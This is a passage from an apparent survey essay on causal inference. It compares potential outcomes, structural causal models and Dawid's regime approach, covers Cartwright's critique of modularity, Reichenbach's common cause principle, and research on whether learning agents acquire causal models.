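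The next assumption is *ignorability*. Among people with the same recorded characteristics L, the treatment A must be independent of each potential outcome:

A ⊥ Y(a) | L, for a = 0 and a = 1

For example, among people with the same education and motivation, those who enrol must be no more likely than the rest to have found work without the programme. If every kind of person also has some chance of each treatment, the adjustment formula gives the average effect, so the two schools would do the same calculation for the kidney stones but justify it differently. Rubin and Imbens start with the design of the study, especially how people came to get the treatment. In a randomised trial the researcher knows this. Elsewhere, researchers look for situations that resemble a trial, or compare their study with a hypothetical trial. The blog post *Causal inference I recommend the classical approach*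 (2019) favours comparison with a hypothetical trial, but allows that graphs can be useful.

### Instruments, thresholds and large graphs

Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, argues that graphs add little to the methods economists use most. One of these methods relies on instruments. Suppose a coin toss decides which patients get the offer of a drug, but patients can refuse it or obtain it elsewhere. Here are some invented figures:

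| | Took the drug | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offered the drug | 70% | 56% |
| Not offered the drug | 10% | 44% |

If the offer affects recovery only through the drug, and never deters anyone from taking it (an assumption called *monotonicity*), then 10% of patients take the drug regardless, 30% never take it, and the other 60%, the "compliers", take it only if offered. The offer affects only the compliers, so the whole gap of 12 percentage points in recovery comes from them. The drug must therefore raise their recovery rate by 0.12/0.60 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

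Imbens and Joshua Angrist proved the general result in 1994. The graph for this trial does not show who the compliers are, and monotonicity restricts a function but removes no arrows from the graph. Using the do-calculus on the graph alone, we can conclude only that the drug's average effect is not identifiable. That is correct for patients as a whole, since the trial gives no information about the drug's effect on the other 40%.

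Another popular method compares people just above and just below a threshold. If a college gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 80, then applicants with 79 and 80 should be nearly alike. A jump in later earnings at 80 then measures the effect of the scholarship on students near the threshold. This works if average potential outcomes change smoothly with the score, an assumption that a DAG cannot express. The main danger is that applicants manipulate their scores to reach 80, so economists check whether suspiciously many score 80 or just above.

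Imbens also doubts that anyone can defend a large graph. One of Pearl's examples concerns the effect of soil fumigation on crop yields, and includes birds and the number of eelworms at four different times. Imbens easily finds two more plausible arrows: birds may eat the crop, and fumigation may affect the birds' other food. Every missing arrow needs a defence, and in social science few of these defences are convincing. Imbens knows of no study in economics that explicitly relies on the frontdoor criterion. Others cite a paper on job training as an example, but the paper acknowledges that the criterion's assumptions don't hold for such programmes.

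Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, replies that an SCM already contains potential outcomes, since Y(x) is the value of Y under do(X = x). Anyone using an SCM can therefore write monotonicity in the same notation as Imbens. Pearl is right about SCMs, but he thereby concedes that the graph alone is not enough. He also suggests that economists may use only a few variables because they cannot handle more without graphs.

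Pearl sees "much truth" in the complaint about missing applications, but he blames economists for rejecting graphs before trying them and points out that epidemiologists now use them routinely. The epidemiologists' experience suggests that graphs help researchers plan and explain a study, but it doesn't show that graphs make the results more accurate. Pearl also names no economic study in his reply whose conclusion a graph has corrected.

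### What a graph makes visible

Pearl has a stronger case when it comes to choosing which variables to adjust for. Researchers who use potential outcomes usually adjust for every recorded variable that precedes the treatment. In one of Pearl's examples this creates a bias:

smoking ← disregard for social norms → no seat belt ← carelessness about health → lung cancer

Only seat-belt use, smoking and cancer are recorded. Seat-belt use is a collider, so this path is blocked unless we adjust for that variable.

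In an extreme version, smoking is harmless. Half the population disregards social norms and, independently, half is careless about health. People smoke if they disregard norms, get cancer if they are careless about health, and leave their seat belts off if either is true. Half of smokers and half of non-smokers then get cancer, which correctly suggests that smoking has no effect. But among people without seat belts, half of the smokers get cancer and all of the non-smokers do, because a non-smoker without a seat belt must be careless about health. Adjusting for seat belts would make smoking look protective.

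Here, A ⊥ Y(a) is true and A ⊥ Y(a) | L is false. A researcher can see this at once from the graph, but the notation doesn't help.

Imbens replies that people who are careless about health probably also smoke more. If so, the estimate is biased with or without the adjustment, and adjusting may bias it less. This is a good objection to the example, but it amounts to adding an arrow to Pearl's graph, which suggests that the graph is useful for discussing the disagreement. *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference*, another blog post, also describes graphs as helpful for understanding colliders, and notes that potential outcomes become awkward when a study involves intermediate outcomes.

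### Single-world intervention graphs

In 2013 Richardson and Robins combined the two notations in the single-world intervention graph (SWIG). In the job-training example, the ordinary graph has the arrows L → A, L → Y and A → Y. To turn it into a SWIG:

1. Split the treatment into two nodes. The node A keeps the incoming arrows and stands for the treatment a person would choose. The node a keeps the outgoing arrows and stands for the treatment that an experimenter imposes.
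2. Relabel everything that a affects as a potential outcome, so that Y becomes Y(a).

The new graph has the arrows L → A, L → Y(a) and a → Y(a). The only path from A to Y(a) runs through L, so L d-separates them and the ignorability assumption follows. If a hidden variable affected both enrolment and employment, it would add an open path, and ignorability would no longer follow.

A SWIG can also reveal independences that are hard to see in the ordinary graph. Pearl discusses an example with two treatments in his textbook *Causality* and says the graph does not imply a certain independence between a treatment and a potential outcome. Wang and colleagues use a SWIG to show that it does.

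Each SWIG represents a single hypothetical world, so Y(0) and Y(1) never appear in the same graph. We can conclude that A is independent of Y(0) and of Y(1) separately given L, but not that A is jointly independent of both. An SCM with independent noise does imply joint independence given L, because one noise term determines both outcomes.

Wang and colleagues count the extra constraints that such an SCM imposes. Suppose L, A and Y each have two values. A full description of a person has seven parts: L, the treatment they would choose at each value of L, and their outcome for each of the four combinations of L and A. The joint distribution of these seven has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 free parameters. Ignorability reduces the number to 123. Independent noise makes L, the pair of treatment choices and the set of four outcomes mutually independent, which leaves 1 + 3 + 15 = 19. Estimating the average effect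 doesn't require the extra 104 constraints.

Most of these constraints are *cross-world* assumptions. An example is the assumption that whether someone would enrol if they were motivated is independent of whether they would find work if they were not. No experiment can test this, even a randomised one, because the experimenter can observe each person in only one of the two worlds, motivated or unmotivated.

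### Natural direct effects

Cross-world assumptions matter when researchers want to separate the routes by which a treatment works. Suppose a drug affects recovery partly by changing blood pressure, M. The *natural direct effect* is the effect the drug would have if each patient's blood pressure stayed as it would have been without the drug:

E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0)]

The first term combines two worlds, since the patient takes the drug but has the blood pressure of an untreated patient. Pearl's mediation formula calculates it from ordinary data:

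E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_m E(Y | A = 1, M = m) · P(M = m | A = 0)

This requires M(0) to be independent of Y(1, m), which holds in an SCM with independent noise but does not follow from a SWIG.

An example shows how much depends on this. Suppose untreated patients never recover, and treated patients recover if their blood pressure is at the level that suits them, which is high for half of them and low for the other half. Half of untreated patients have high blood pressure. The drug resets blood pressure at random, again to high in half of cases. There are two possibilities:

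- Untreated blood pressure is unrelated to the level that suits the patient. Giving the drug while keeping blood pressure at its untreated level would cure half of the patients, so the natural direct effect is 50 percentage points, as the formula predicts.
- Every patient's untreated blood pressure is the level that suits them. The same treatment would then cure everybody, and the effect is 100 points.

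Experimenters who assign the drug and set blood pressure high or low would get identical results in both cases. They could instead measure each patient's blood pressure beforehand and hold it there, but this works only if that pressure would have stayed the same without the drug. They can directly measure the drug's effect with everyone's blood pressure fixed at one level, and that effect is 50 points at either level.

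A defender of SCMs can reply that the second case involves a hidden common cause, because something about the patient affects both untreated blood pressure and recovery. A doctor who knows the biology may have good reason to rule this out, but the estimate then depends on a judgement that no trial can correct. Wang and colleagues agree that structural equations make such assumptions easier to understand, because the equations describe a process instead of an independence between hypothetical outcomes. They recommend defining the question with potential outcomes, using a graph or an SCM to judge the assumptions, and keeping only the assumptions the answer needs.

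### Dawid's account without counterfactuals

Dawid defines causal effects by comparing *regimes*, the different ways a treatment can come about. For the kidney stones, let F be "observe" if doctors choose the treatment, "A" if everybody gets open surgery, and "B" if everybody gets the puncture method. The causal effect is the difference between the distributions of recovery under F = A and F = B. This definition does not involve what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment.

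Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, surveys the meanings that people attach to DAGs and prefers the *augmented* DAG, which includes the regime as a node. Here F has an arrow to treatment T but none to stone size Z or recovery R. The missing arrows mean that the mix of stone sizes is the same in every regime, and that patients with the same size of stone and the same treatment recover equally often in every regime. Therefore

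P(r | F = A) = Σ_z P(r | z, T = A, F = A) · P(z | F = A) = Σ_z P(r | z, T = A) · P(z)

This is the adjustment formula once more, without structural equations or noise terms.

In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid (2010) warns that researchers too readily draw causal conclusions from independences in observational data. If a graph represents only independences, X → Y means the same as X ← Y. Adding a regime node F for X distinguishes the two, much as the intervention variables did in causal discovery. F → X → Y implies that Y is independent of the regime once X is known, whereas F → X ← Y implies that Y is independent of the regime when X is not known. Testing these implications requires data from more than one regime.

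Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, considers Dawid's framework compatible with causal graphs in many respects. Their main disagreement is about counterfactuals.

### When half recover with or without the drug

Suppose that half the patients recover in each arm of a large trial. The drug may do nothing, like the treatment in the first of the earlier two-coin models, or it may save half the patients and harm the other half. Let s be the share who would recover only with the drug. Since half recover with it, a share of 0.5 − s must recover either way. Since half recover without it, s must also be the share who recover only without it. Every value of s from 0 to 0.5 fits the trial:

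| | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recover either way | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Recover only with the drug | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Recover only without it | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Never recover | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Treated patients who recovered because of the drug, as a share of all treated patients who recovered | 0% | 50% | 100% |

A larger trial would give the same result, but recording more about the patients might help. For example, if the drug saves men and harms women, the results for each sex will show it. However, s remains unknown if nobody has measured the characteristic that makes the difference.

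A doctor who only wants to give the next patient the best chance of recovery does not need to know s, because the chance is 50% with or without the drug. Dawid calls such questions "effects of causes" and, as *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports, considers counterfactuals unnecessary for them. If a treated patient dies and the family sues, a court may want to know whether the patient would have lived without the drug. This is a question about "causes of effects", and the answer is certainly no if s = 0 and certainly yes if s = 0.5. Explaining why a particular patient recovered also depends on s.

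The value of s also matters to anyone who thinks that harming a patient is worse than failing to save one. They might tolerate a useless drug but not one that kills half its users and saves the other half. Pearl and others have proposed using counterfactuals of this kind to choose treatments for individual patients. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided" and argue that decisions should depend only on outcomes that can actually occur. Dawid also calls it "utterly meaningless" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023).

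However, the following example supports Pearl's claim that data can answer some counterfactual questions. Suppose that outside the trial half of the patients choose the drug, and that everybody recovers. Those who decline the drug recover without it. Since only half of all patients would recover without the drug, those who choose it must need it. By the same reasoning, the drug would harm those who decline it, so s = 0.5. But Dawid could reach the same practical advice without counterfactuals, by treating the patient's preference as another recorded characteristic and comparing regimes among patients who share it.

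Otherwise the answer has to come from an assumption, such as that the drug harms nobody, which gives s = 0. An SCM's equations can also build in an answer. *The Book of Why*, by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, predicts what Alice, who has a high-school degree, would earn with a college degree. The calculation keeps her noise term unchanged, as in the earlier example with Y := 2X + U. Imbens objects that somebody who does unusually well in jobs for high-school graduates may not do so in jobs for college graduates. Economists sometimes make this assumption too, but Imbens wants them to state it openly because the prediction depends on it.

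### Counterfactuals without determinism

Pearl can give every counterfactual a definite meaning by assuming that each patient has a hidden *response variable*, which fixes what would happen to them with and without the drug. In the trial, this variable would assign each patient to one of the first four rows of the table. Dawid doubts that such a variable always exists. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), the philosopher Sander Beckers tries to find a middle way by allowing structural equations to have several possible results for the same inputs. In the counterfactual world, a variable keeps its actual value if its inputs are unchanged.

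Beckers (2025) argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that even a deterministic world can require such models. Suppose a variable U determines Y and its values cannot be subdivided, but our model records only whether U = u. To make this coarser model deterministic, we would have to add a variable that explains the remaining variation in Y. An SCM lets its variables be set in any combination, so the added variable could take different values while U = u. It would then subdivide u, which has no subdivisions, so it could not represent anything real.

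If a model includes every cause, Beckers treats the potential outcomes as independent. Knowing that a treated patient recovered then gives no information about what would have happened without the drug, so the chance that they would not have recovered without it is 50%, as in the middle column of the table. Beckers cites a similar example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which someone plays Russian roulette with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each with one bullet. If they spin the six-chamber gun and die, independence implies a 6/7 chance that they would have survived with the seven-chamber gun. Dawid briefly suggested the same independence assumption in 2000, and Beckers proves that the resulting probabilities match those in a recent proposal by Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern.

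*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) extends this work to actual causation, the question of whether one particular event caused another, which is often what matters for blame. But the 50% answer depends on the model including every cause. This is plausible for computer programs and some manufacturing processes, because people built them and know how they work. It is much less plausible for a drug trial, where unrecorded genes or habits may well determine who benefits. Without further assumptions, the trial is compatible with any answer from 0% to 100%.

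## The view that complex systems lack the separable mechanisms the framework assumes

Rubin, Robins and Dawid do without parts of the SCM, but they still rely on comparing a treatment with its absence while everything else works as before. Nancy Cartwright doubts that most systems allow one part to be changed without altering how the rest works. Lange and Kording raise a similar doubt in machine learning. They accept that SCMs work well in medicine and economics, where an expert has usually defined the variables, but think SCMs are a poor description of the everyday world in which people and robots act.

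### The carburettor and the toaster

Modularity requires that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Cartwright, in *Causation*, tests this on the part of a carburettor that controls how much fuel enters the chamber before ignition:

fuel in chamber := f(airflow; α) · pumped fuel + α′ · fuel leaving the emulsion tube

airflow := g(air pressure; β)

fuel leaving the emulsion tube := h(fuel in the tube, air pressure; γ)

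air pressure := j(suction of the pistons, throttle setting; σ)

The Greek letters stand for features that determine how each cause acts, and all five depend on the shape of the chamber. An engineer who wants to change one equation has to reshape the chamber, which changes the others too. Engineers design carburettors this way because a separate part for every causal connection would waste space and material. Suppose a mechanic widens the venturi, the narrow passage the air speeds through, to let in more fuel. This also changes the drop in air pressure that sucks the fuel out, so the car may accelerate less than before.

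Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, considers a second version of the assumption, in which every variable has some cause of its own that affects no other variable directly. In an SCM, the noise terms usually serve as these causes. In a toaster, a lever pushes the rack open and also breaks the electrical circuit. A bolt fixes the rack to the lever, so nothing in a working toaster can move the rack alone. Cartwright adds that if causation always required a separate cause for each variable, it would be impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse.

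The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that the causes we name are never complete. For example, the rack's movement also depends on the bolt, while the break in the circuit does not. Cartwright answers that the bolt explains why the lever moves the rack in this design, and is not a further cause inside the toaster. The bolt would also make a poor noise term, because every toaster that matches the design has a tight bolt, and in a batch from a real factory, loose bolts may occur alongside other faults.

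### Overruling a mechanism without changing it

Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, objects that an intervention only has to overrule a mechanism. Two falling objects have accelerations a₁ = g and a₂ = g, where g is the pull of gravity. We can't change g for one object alone, but we can catch the first. The hand adds a force f, so

a₁ = g + f/m₁ = 0 when f = −g · m₁

while a₂ is still g. In the same way, a flow regulator in the emulsion tube could fix the flow of fuel without reshaping the chamber.

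This answers much of the carburettor objection, since do(X = x) sets a value without changing the shape. An SCM can also represent a change of shape if we add the shape as a variable with an arrow to each of the four quantities, so that a single intervention on it alters all four. But to predict the result, we need data on carburettors of different shapes, or equations from an engineer who understands them.

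The toaster is a harder case for Pearl's framework. The arrow from lever to rack implies that holding the rack in place has no effect on the lever, but the bolt connecting them transmits force both ways, so the lever stops too. We could remove the bolt first, but the result would then describe a different machine.

Pearl answers more generally that replacing an equation is an operation on symbols and need not correspond to anything an experimenter can do. No government can stop people smoking, but "the effect of smoking on cancer" still has a meaning, and experiments on cigarette advertising may help to measure it. This is a good defence where such indirect evidence exists, but in the toaster example, no experiment that leaves the bolt in place can show what would happen if the lever moved and the rack did not.

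Cartwright thinks that asking what a clean intervention would do makes good sense for modular systems. She objects only to treating modularity as part of what causation means.

### Manipulation and the Markov condition

Hausman and Woodward (1999) give a more ambitious defence in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, arguing that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is already committed to the Markov condition.

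Suppose C causes both X and Y, and X does not affect Y. Once we know C, any remaining variation in X comes from causes specific to X, so it resembles an intervention on X. If Y still varied with X, Y would seem to respond to interventions on X, even though X does not cause it. X and Y should therefore be independent given C.

The argument requires X to have causes of its own, and Cartwright denies that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes her best-known counterexample, an imaginary chemical factory. When the factory starts its process, it produces a useful chemical with probability 0.8, purely by chance, and it releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Neither substance causes the other, but they are still dependent once the process has started, because they appear together with probability 0.8 rather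 than the 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 that independence would require.

Clark Glymour objects that no such factory exists. In a real factory, some intermediate step in the reaction would presumably determine both outcomes, and the outcomes would be independent once we knew whether that step had happened. The example shows that we can imagine causation without the Markov condition, but not that the condition often fails in practice.

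The factory also shows that modularity can hold when the Markov condition fails. A filter on the chimney would remove the pollutant without affecting the chemical, so we can intervene on one variable alone. An SCM with dependent noise can describe this case. A randomised experiment would also work, as Cartwright points out for cases of this kind. If the managers run the process on randomly chosen days, they will correctly find that it causes both products. But the PC algorithm, which relies on the Markov condition, could wrongly keep an edge between the chemical and the pollutant.

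Hausman and Woodward accepted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument and rebuilt it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that violations of the condition would be spontaneous correlations, which we do not expect to find. Cartwright calls the proof invalid in *From metaphysics to method* (2006). In her view, its premise makes passing a certain test sufficient for a relation to be causal, but does not establish that every causal relation can pass it.

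### Interventions that act by several routes

Even when a clean intervention is possible, the available one may be messy. Cartwright's example is the placebo effect. Giving patients a pill puts a drug into their blood, but it may also make them feel cared for and expect to recover. In a linear model, let the pill raise the amount of drug by b₁ and optimism by b₂, and let each unit of these raise the chance of recovery by c₁ and c₂. The total effect of the pill is then

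b₁c₁ + b₂c₂

Randomly assigning the pill measures only this sum. To isolate the drug's own effect, medical researchers give the control group a dummy pill, which has the effect b₂c₂, and subtract that effect from the sum. If recovery rises by 30 percentage points with the real pill and 12 with the dummy, the drug itself accounts for 18 points. Researchers rarely look for a way to give the drug without affecting the patient's mood.

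Cartwright concludes that we can learn about causes without a clean intervention. But the example does not count against SCMs, which can easily represent a pill with two effects. In practice, somebody has to suspect the second effect before they can model it. Doctors know about placebo effects, but a biologist who switches off a gene may not know which other genes the procedure disturbs.

Government policies raise the same problem. Cartwright argues that we usually want to know what a policy will do as officials actually carry it out, including its side effects. Pearl replies that we can break a complicated intervention into simple ones and calculate their joint effect. This works if we know which mechanisms the policy changes, but that is often the hardest thing to find out.

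### Correlation without a causal arrow

According to Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, published in 1956, if two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, then A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case, C must make each event more likely, and A and B must be independent both when C occurs and when it does not. The Markov condition is often seen as a modern version of this principle. Lange and Kording note that researchers appeal to it to justify assuming independent noise.

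Reichenbach's example is a theatre company whose two leading actors usually eat together. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, independently of the other. Then each is ill on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 0.17² ≈ 2.9% of nights. Because they share the food, both are ill on 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 7.3% of nights.

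Elliott Sober's *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001) gives a case that seems to have no such explanation. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain both rise over time, each for its own reasons. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces the figures:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
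| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Both quantities are above their averages in the same half of the years. If they were independent, both would be above average in only a quarter of the years. The correlation between the two rows is 0.99.

The economist Kevin Hoover replies that this association in a sample need not reflect any dependence between the underlying probabilities. Each year's values start from those of the year before, so the eight years are not independent draws from one distribution. If we compared the fifth year across many possible histories with the same two trends but unrelated yearly fluctuations, a high sea level would not help us predict the price of bread. The correlation appears only when we pool different years. The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation is genuine but attributes it to mixing populations, here different periods, within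 which the two quantities are independent.

Comparing year-to-year changes removes most of the effect. In Sober's figures, the correlation between the changes is 0.47, which is far from significant with seven changes. It comes entirely from the one year in which the sea rose by 3 instead of 1.

These replies protect the principle but also narrow it. *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause* (Reiss, 2007) finds problems both with attempts to explain the example away and with the claim that it has no practical consequences. We observe only one history, and a discovery algorithm that treats the years as independent samples will connect bread prices to sea levels. FCI may report a hidden common cause. We could add the year to the graph as a cause of both, but nobody can intervene on the year, and it only stands in for whatever drives each trend.

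We also cannot settle mathematically whether a common cause exists. Hofer-Szabó and co-authors proved that for any finite set of correlations, we can enlarge the probability model to include events that meet all of Reichenbach's numerical conditions. Reichenbach's principle is therefore informative only if we also require these events to be real causes. Lange and Kording argue that even if every correlation has a physical explanation, modelling it with causal arrows may not be useful.

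### Arrows that depend on the action

Lange and Kording give two examples in which people reason easily about causes but a simple DAG fails. One, taken from Cohen, is a ring of dominoes in which each can knock over either neighbour. If we push a domino clockwise, the fall travels clockwise, and if we push it the other way, every arrow in the DAG reverses. The DAG that describes the event therefore depends on the intervention, whereas an SCM's graph is supposed to be specified before anyone intervenes.

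The other example is a collision between two billiard balls of equal mass. Ball A rolls at speed 1 towards ball B, which is at rest. After the collision, A is at rest and B moves at speed 1, so A seems to have launched B. To an observer who keeps moving at A's initial velocity, A is at rest before the collision and B approaches at speed 1. Afterwards, B is at rest and A moves away at speed 1, so B seems to have launched A.

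We can deal with both examples by unrolling them in time, using a separate variable for each object at each moment. A domino is down at the next moment if it is already down or if a neighbour is falling towards it. This rule is the same for every domino and every push, and all arrows run from one moment to the next, so the graph has no cycles. The push determines only which arrows make a difference. Each ball's position and velocity can affect both balls at the next moment, regardless of who is watching.

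So a single SCM can predict what happens in either case, but the unrolled graph is much larger. With 20 dominoes and 100 moments, it has 2,000 variables, and gluing down one domino becomes an intervention on 100 of them. The unrolled graph of the collision also loses the short, useful explanation that A launched B. Lange and Kording call this graph accurate but cumbersome, and prefer models that change with the situation and the agent's goals. Their examples are therefore better evidence about which models are convenient than about what SCMs can express.

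### Mechanisms that resemble one another

Lange and Kording point out that using knowledge of one mechanism to make guesses about another conflicts with the principle of independent causal mechanisms in its information sense. For example, somebody who walks into a dark room and finds an unfamiliar button on the wall will guess that it turns on the light, because switches elsewhere do.

The conflict does not affect the do-operator, because pressing one switch does not change how other switches work. It does affect learning, because a system that treats every mechanism as a separate draw has to learn about each new switch from scratch. A natural fix is to let the mechanisms of similar objects share a type, so that evidence about one switch changes our beliefs about switches in general. According to Lange and Kording, building such types into SCMs has sped up causal learning, but it means modifying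 or abandoning this form of independence.

### People who affect one another

Most causal methods also treat each person as a separate copy of the same SCM. Vaccines and job training can break this assumption, and the resulting error can be as large as the estimated effect. Suppose a town has 100 jobseekers and 50 vacancies, and employers always prefer trained applicants. If a randomised trial trains 50 of the jobseekers, all 50 get jobs and nobody else does, so training appears to raise employment by 100 percentage points. But if the town trains everybody, 50 people get jobs, the same number as if it had trained nobody.

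The trial is right about what training does for one person when half of the others have it. It cannot tell the town what a programme for everybody would do. An SCM can represent the problem by making each person's job depend on the training of all 100:

Jobᵢ := f(T₁, …, T₁₀₀, Nᵢ)

The whole town is then a single observation, so data on 100 people no longer amount to 100 samples. If people rarely look for work elsewhere, researchers can randomise whole towns. Alternatively, they can make assumptions about who affects whom. They might assume, for example, that a vaccination protects only people in the same household. In a national market, almost everyone affects everyone else through prices, and there may be no second market to compare it with.

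Other people's intentions can also mislead a learner. Lange and Kording mention parents who let their children win games. A child who does not realise this may conclude that its moves cause it to win, so it has to understand what its parents want in order to learn the right causal model.

### Wrong models that are useful

Loftus (2024), in *Position*, replies to critics of causal models that all models are approximations and should be judged as tools for a purpose. Classical mechanics is false, but that is no objection to using it in a self-driving car's software. Loftus also proposes testing whether an objection to causal models applies equally to a purely predictive model of the same data. Sober's example does, since predicting bread prices from the Venetian sea level is also a bad idea, so it is not an argument against causal models in particular. Cartwright's objection does not apply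 to predictive models, because they make no claim about what happens when somebody intervenes.

Loftus adds that avoiding causal models does not stop people from drawing causal conclusions. In a review of observational studies from four leading medical journals, 56% recommended a medical practice, and only 14% of those called for a randomised trial to confirm the result. An explicit causal model at least allows its assumptions to be refuted. If an experiment changes X and Y does not respond, the result is evidence against the graph X → Y, but not against a model that only predicts Y from X.

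Lange and Kording also put usefulness first, but they conclude that machine learning researchers should worry less about proving that a method recovers the one true graph and more about whether a model is simple and accurate enough to act on. The gas law PV = nRT, for example, predicts what happens when somebody changes the pressure, volume or temperature of a gas, without describing the underlying mechanism. Kungurtsev, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, likewise consider causal methods useful as long as researchers do not overstate the results. They report finding no paper in which a graph learned from real data passed all of its independence tests.

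The pragmatic reply is convincing as a defence of using SCMs at all, but it gives no reason to trust a particular one. Engineers know the speeds at which classical mechanics becomes too inaccurate. Researchers who draw a causal graph of a cell or an economy often have no comparable estimate of how much an intervention on one part will disturb the others, so they cannot tell whether their approximation is good enough.

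## The view that general learning systems acquire causal knowledge without an explicit graph

Many machine learning researchers expect capable systems to pick up causal knowledge without being given a graph. They point to three sources of this knowledge that a table of observations lacks: text that describes experiments and their results, actions whose effects an agent can observe, and training on simulated problems, which can teach a network to do causal inference.

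Lange and Kording mention students who spend the least time on problem sets and get the highest grades. More records of study time and grades would not show whether aptitude explains the pattern. But a language model can read a teacher's explanation, or a report of a trial that required some students to spend longer on their work, and either might show whether it does.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

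Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that experimental results are still interventional data, not observational data, when somebody reads about them rather than running the experiment. They tested whether a system that only copies others' experiments can learn to experiment for itself.

In the main test, each round had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The agent had five steps in which to set variables and watch the others, and then had to make one named variable as large as possible. It learned only by copying an expert, which set each variable once and then worked out the best action. D never affected E in the training graphs, even indirectly, but the strongest influence on E in the test graphs ran through D. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's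 more closely than those of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. The task was to determine by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features determined the reward. The model could then identify the third feature when it determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

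These results are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training data contained interventions and the agent performed more itself. A follow-up experiment confirmed that observing the test system without intervening was not enough. The graphs were small and acyclic, and the agent had a near-perfect expert to copy, which models trained on internet text do not have.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) compared the value of interventions in the training data with that of a graph. The models learned to predict simulated tasks in which several agents must coordinate. In the demonstrations, each agent acted at random with probability σ and otherwise followed an expert. Without random actions, a model can confuse the agents' habits with the way the environment works. A driving model, for example, might learn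 to accelerate when the next car moves instead of when the light turns green.

Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate causal graphs also did better in new conditions. This correlation disappeared among models with the same σ, the randomness of the actions, which was a confounder because more random actions improved both the graph and the predictions. Given the same data, a model without a graph did as well as one with it. The graph helped when agents saw only part of the scene or when the layout changed, but a corrupted graph was worse than none.

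### What a robust agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that makes good decisions under enough distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The result holds regardless of the agent's training method or architecture.

In their setting, a DAG links the variables of the environment, with no common causes left out. The agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision, which earns a score called its utility. *Regret* is the gap between the agent's average utility and the best achievable. A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that uses only that variable's own value, such as fixing it, flipping it or adding 1 to it. The theorem assumes that:

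- The decision affects the utility but not the environment. This covers classification but not most control tasks, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment's variables.
- The agent's regret is at most δ under every random mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it cannot see. The agent may know which mixture is in force.

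If δ = 0, the agent's decisions almost always determine the graph and the joint distribution of all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. The exceptions have measure zero. In one of them, a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average, so it never affects the best decision. If δ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing.

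The proof extracts the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent guesses whether a field will have a good harvest, and scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Irrigation raises the chance of a good harvest from 30% to 80%. We do not know these figures and see only the agent's guesses.

1. Tell the agent that somebody will irrigate every field. It guesses "good".
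2. Tell it instead that hail will destroy every harvest. It guesses "bad".
3. Tell it that each field has a probability q of irrigation and will otherwise lose its harvest to hail. The chance of a good harvest is 0.8q, so a perfect agent switches its guess at q = 0.625, where this chance is one half.
4. Divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 80%.

A similar mixture of "no irrigation" and "guaranteed good harvest" gives the 30%. The two figures differ, so irrigation affects the harvest. If irrigation and the harvest only shared a common cause, such as the farmer's wealth, the two figures would be equal. The full proof repeats this for every variable, working backwards from the utility along the arrows. An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late, so its model is only approximate.

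Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these shifts. But neither result shows that ordinary training produces such an agent. An agent that responds well to every intervention already knows a great deal about interventions, and observational data rarely provide this knowledge. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new conditions sometimes requires causal discovery, which the agent cannot do if its training data leave the graph undetermined.

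The theorem also assumes that a DAG describes the environment. Richens and Everitt justify this assumption with Reichenbach's principle, whose scope is disputed, as the Venetian example showed. The theorem is therefore not evidence against critics who doubt that the world has this structure.

### What a general agent must know

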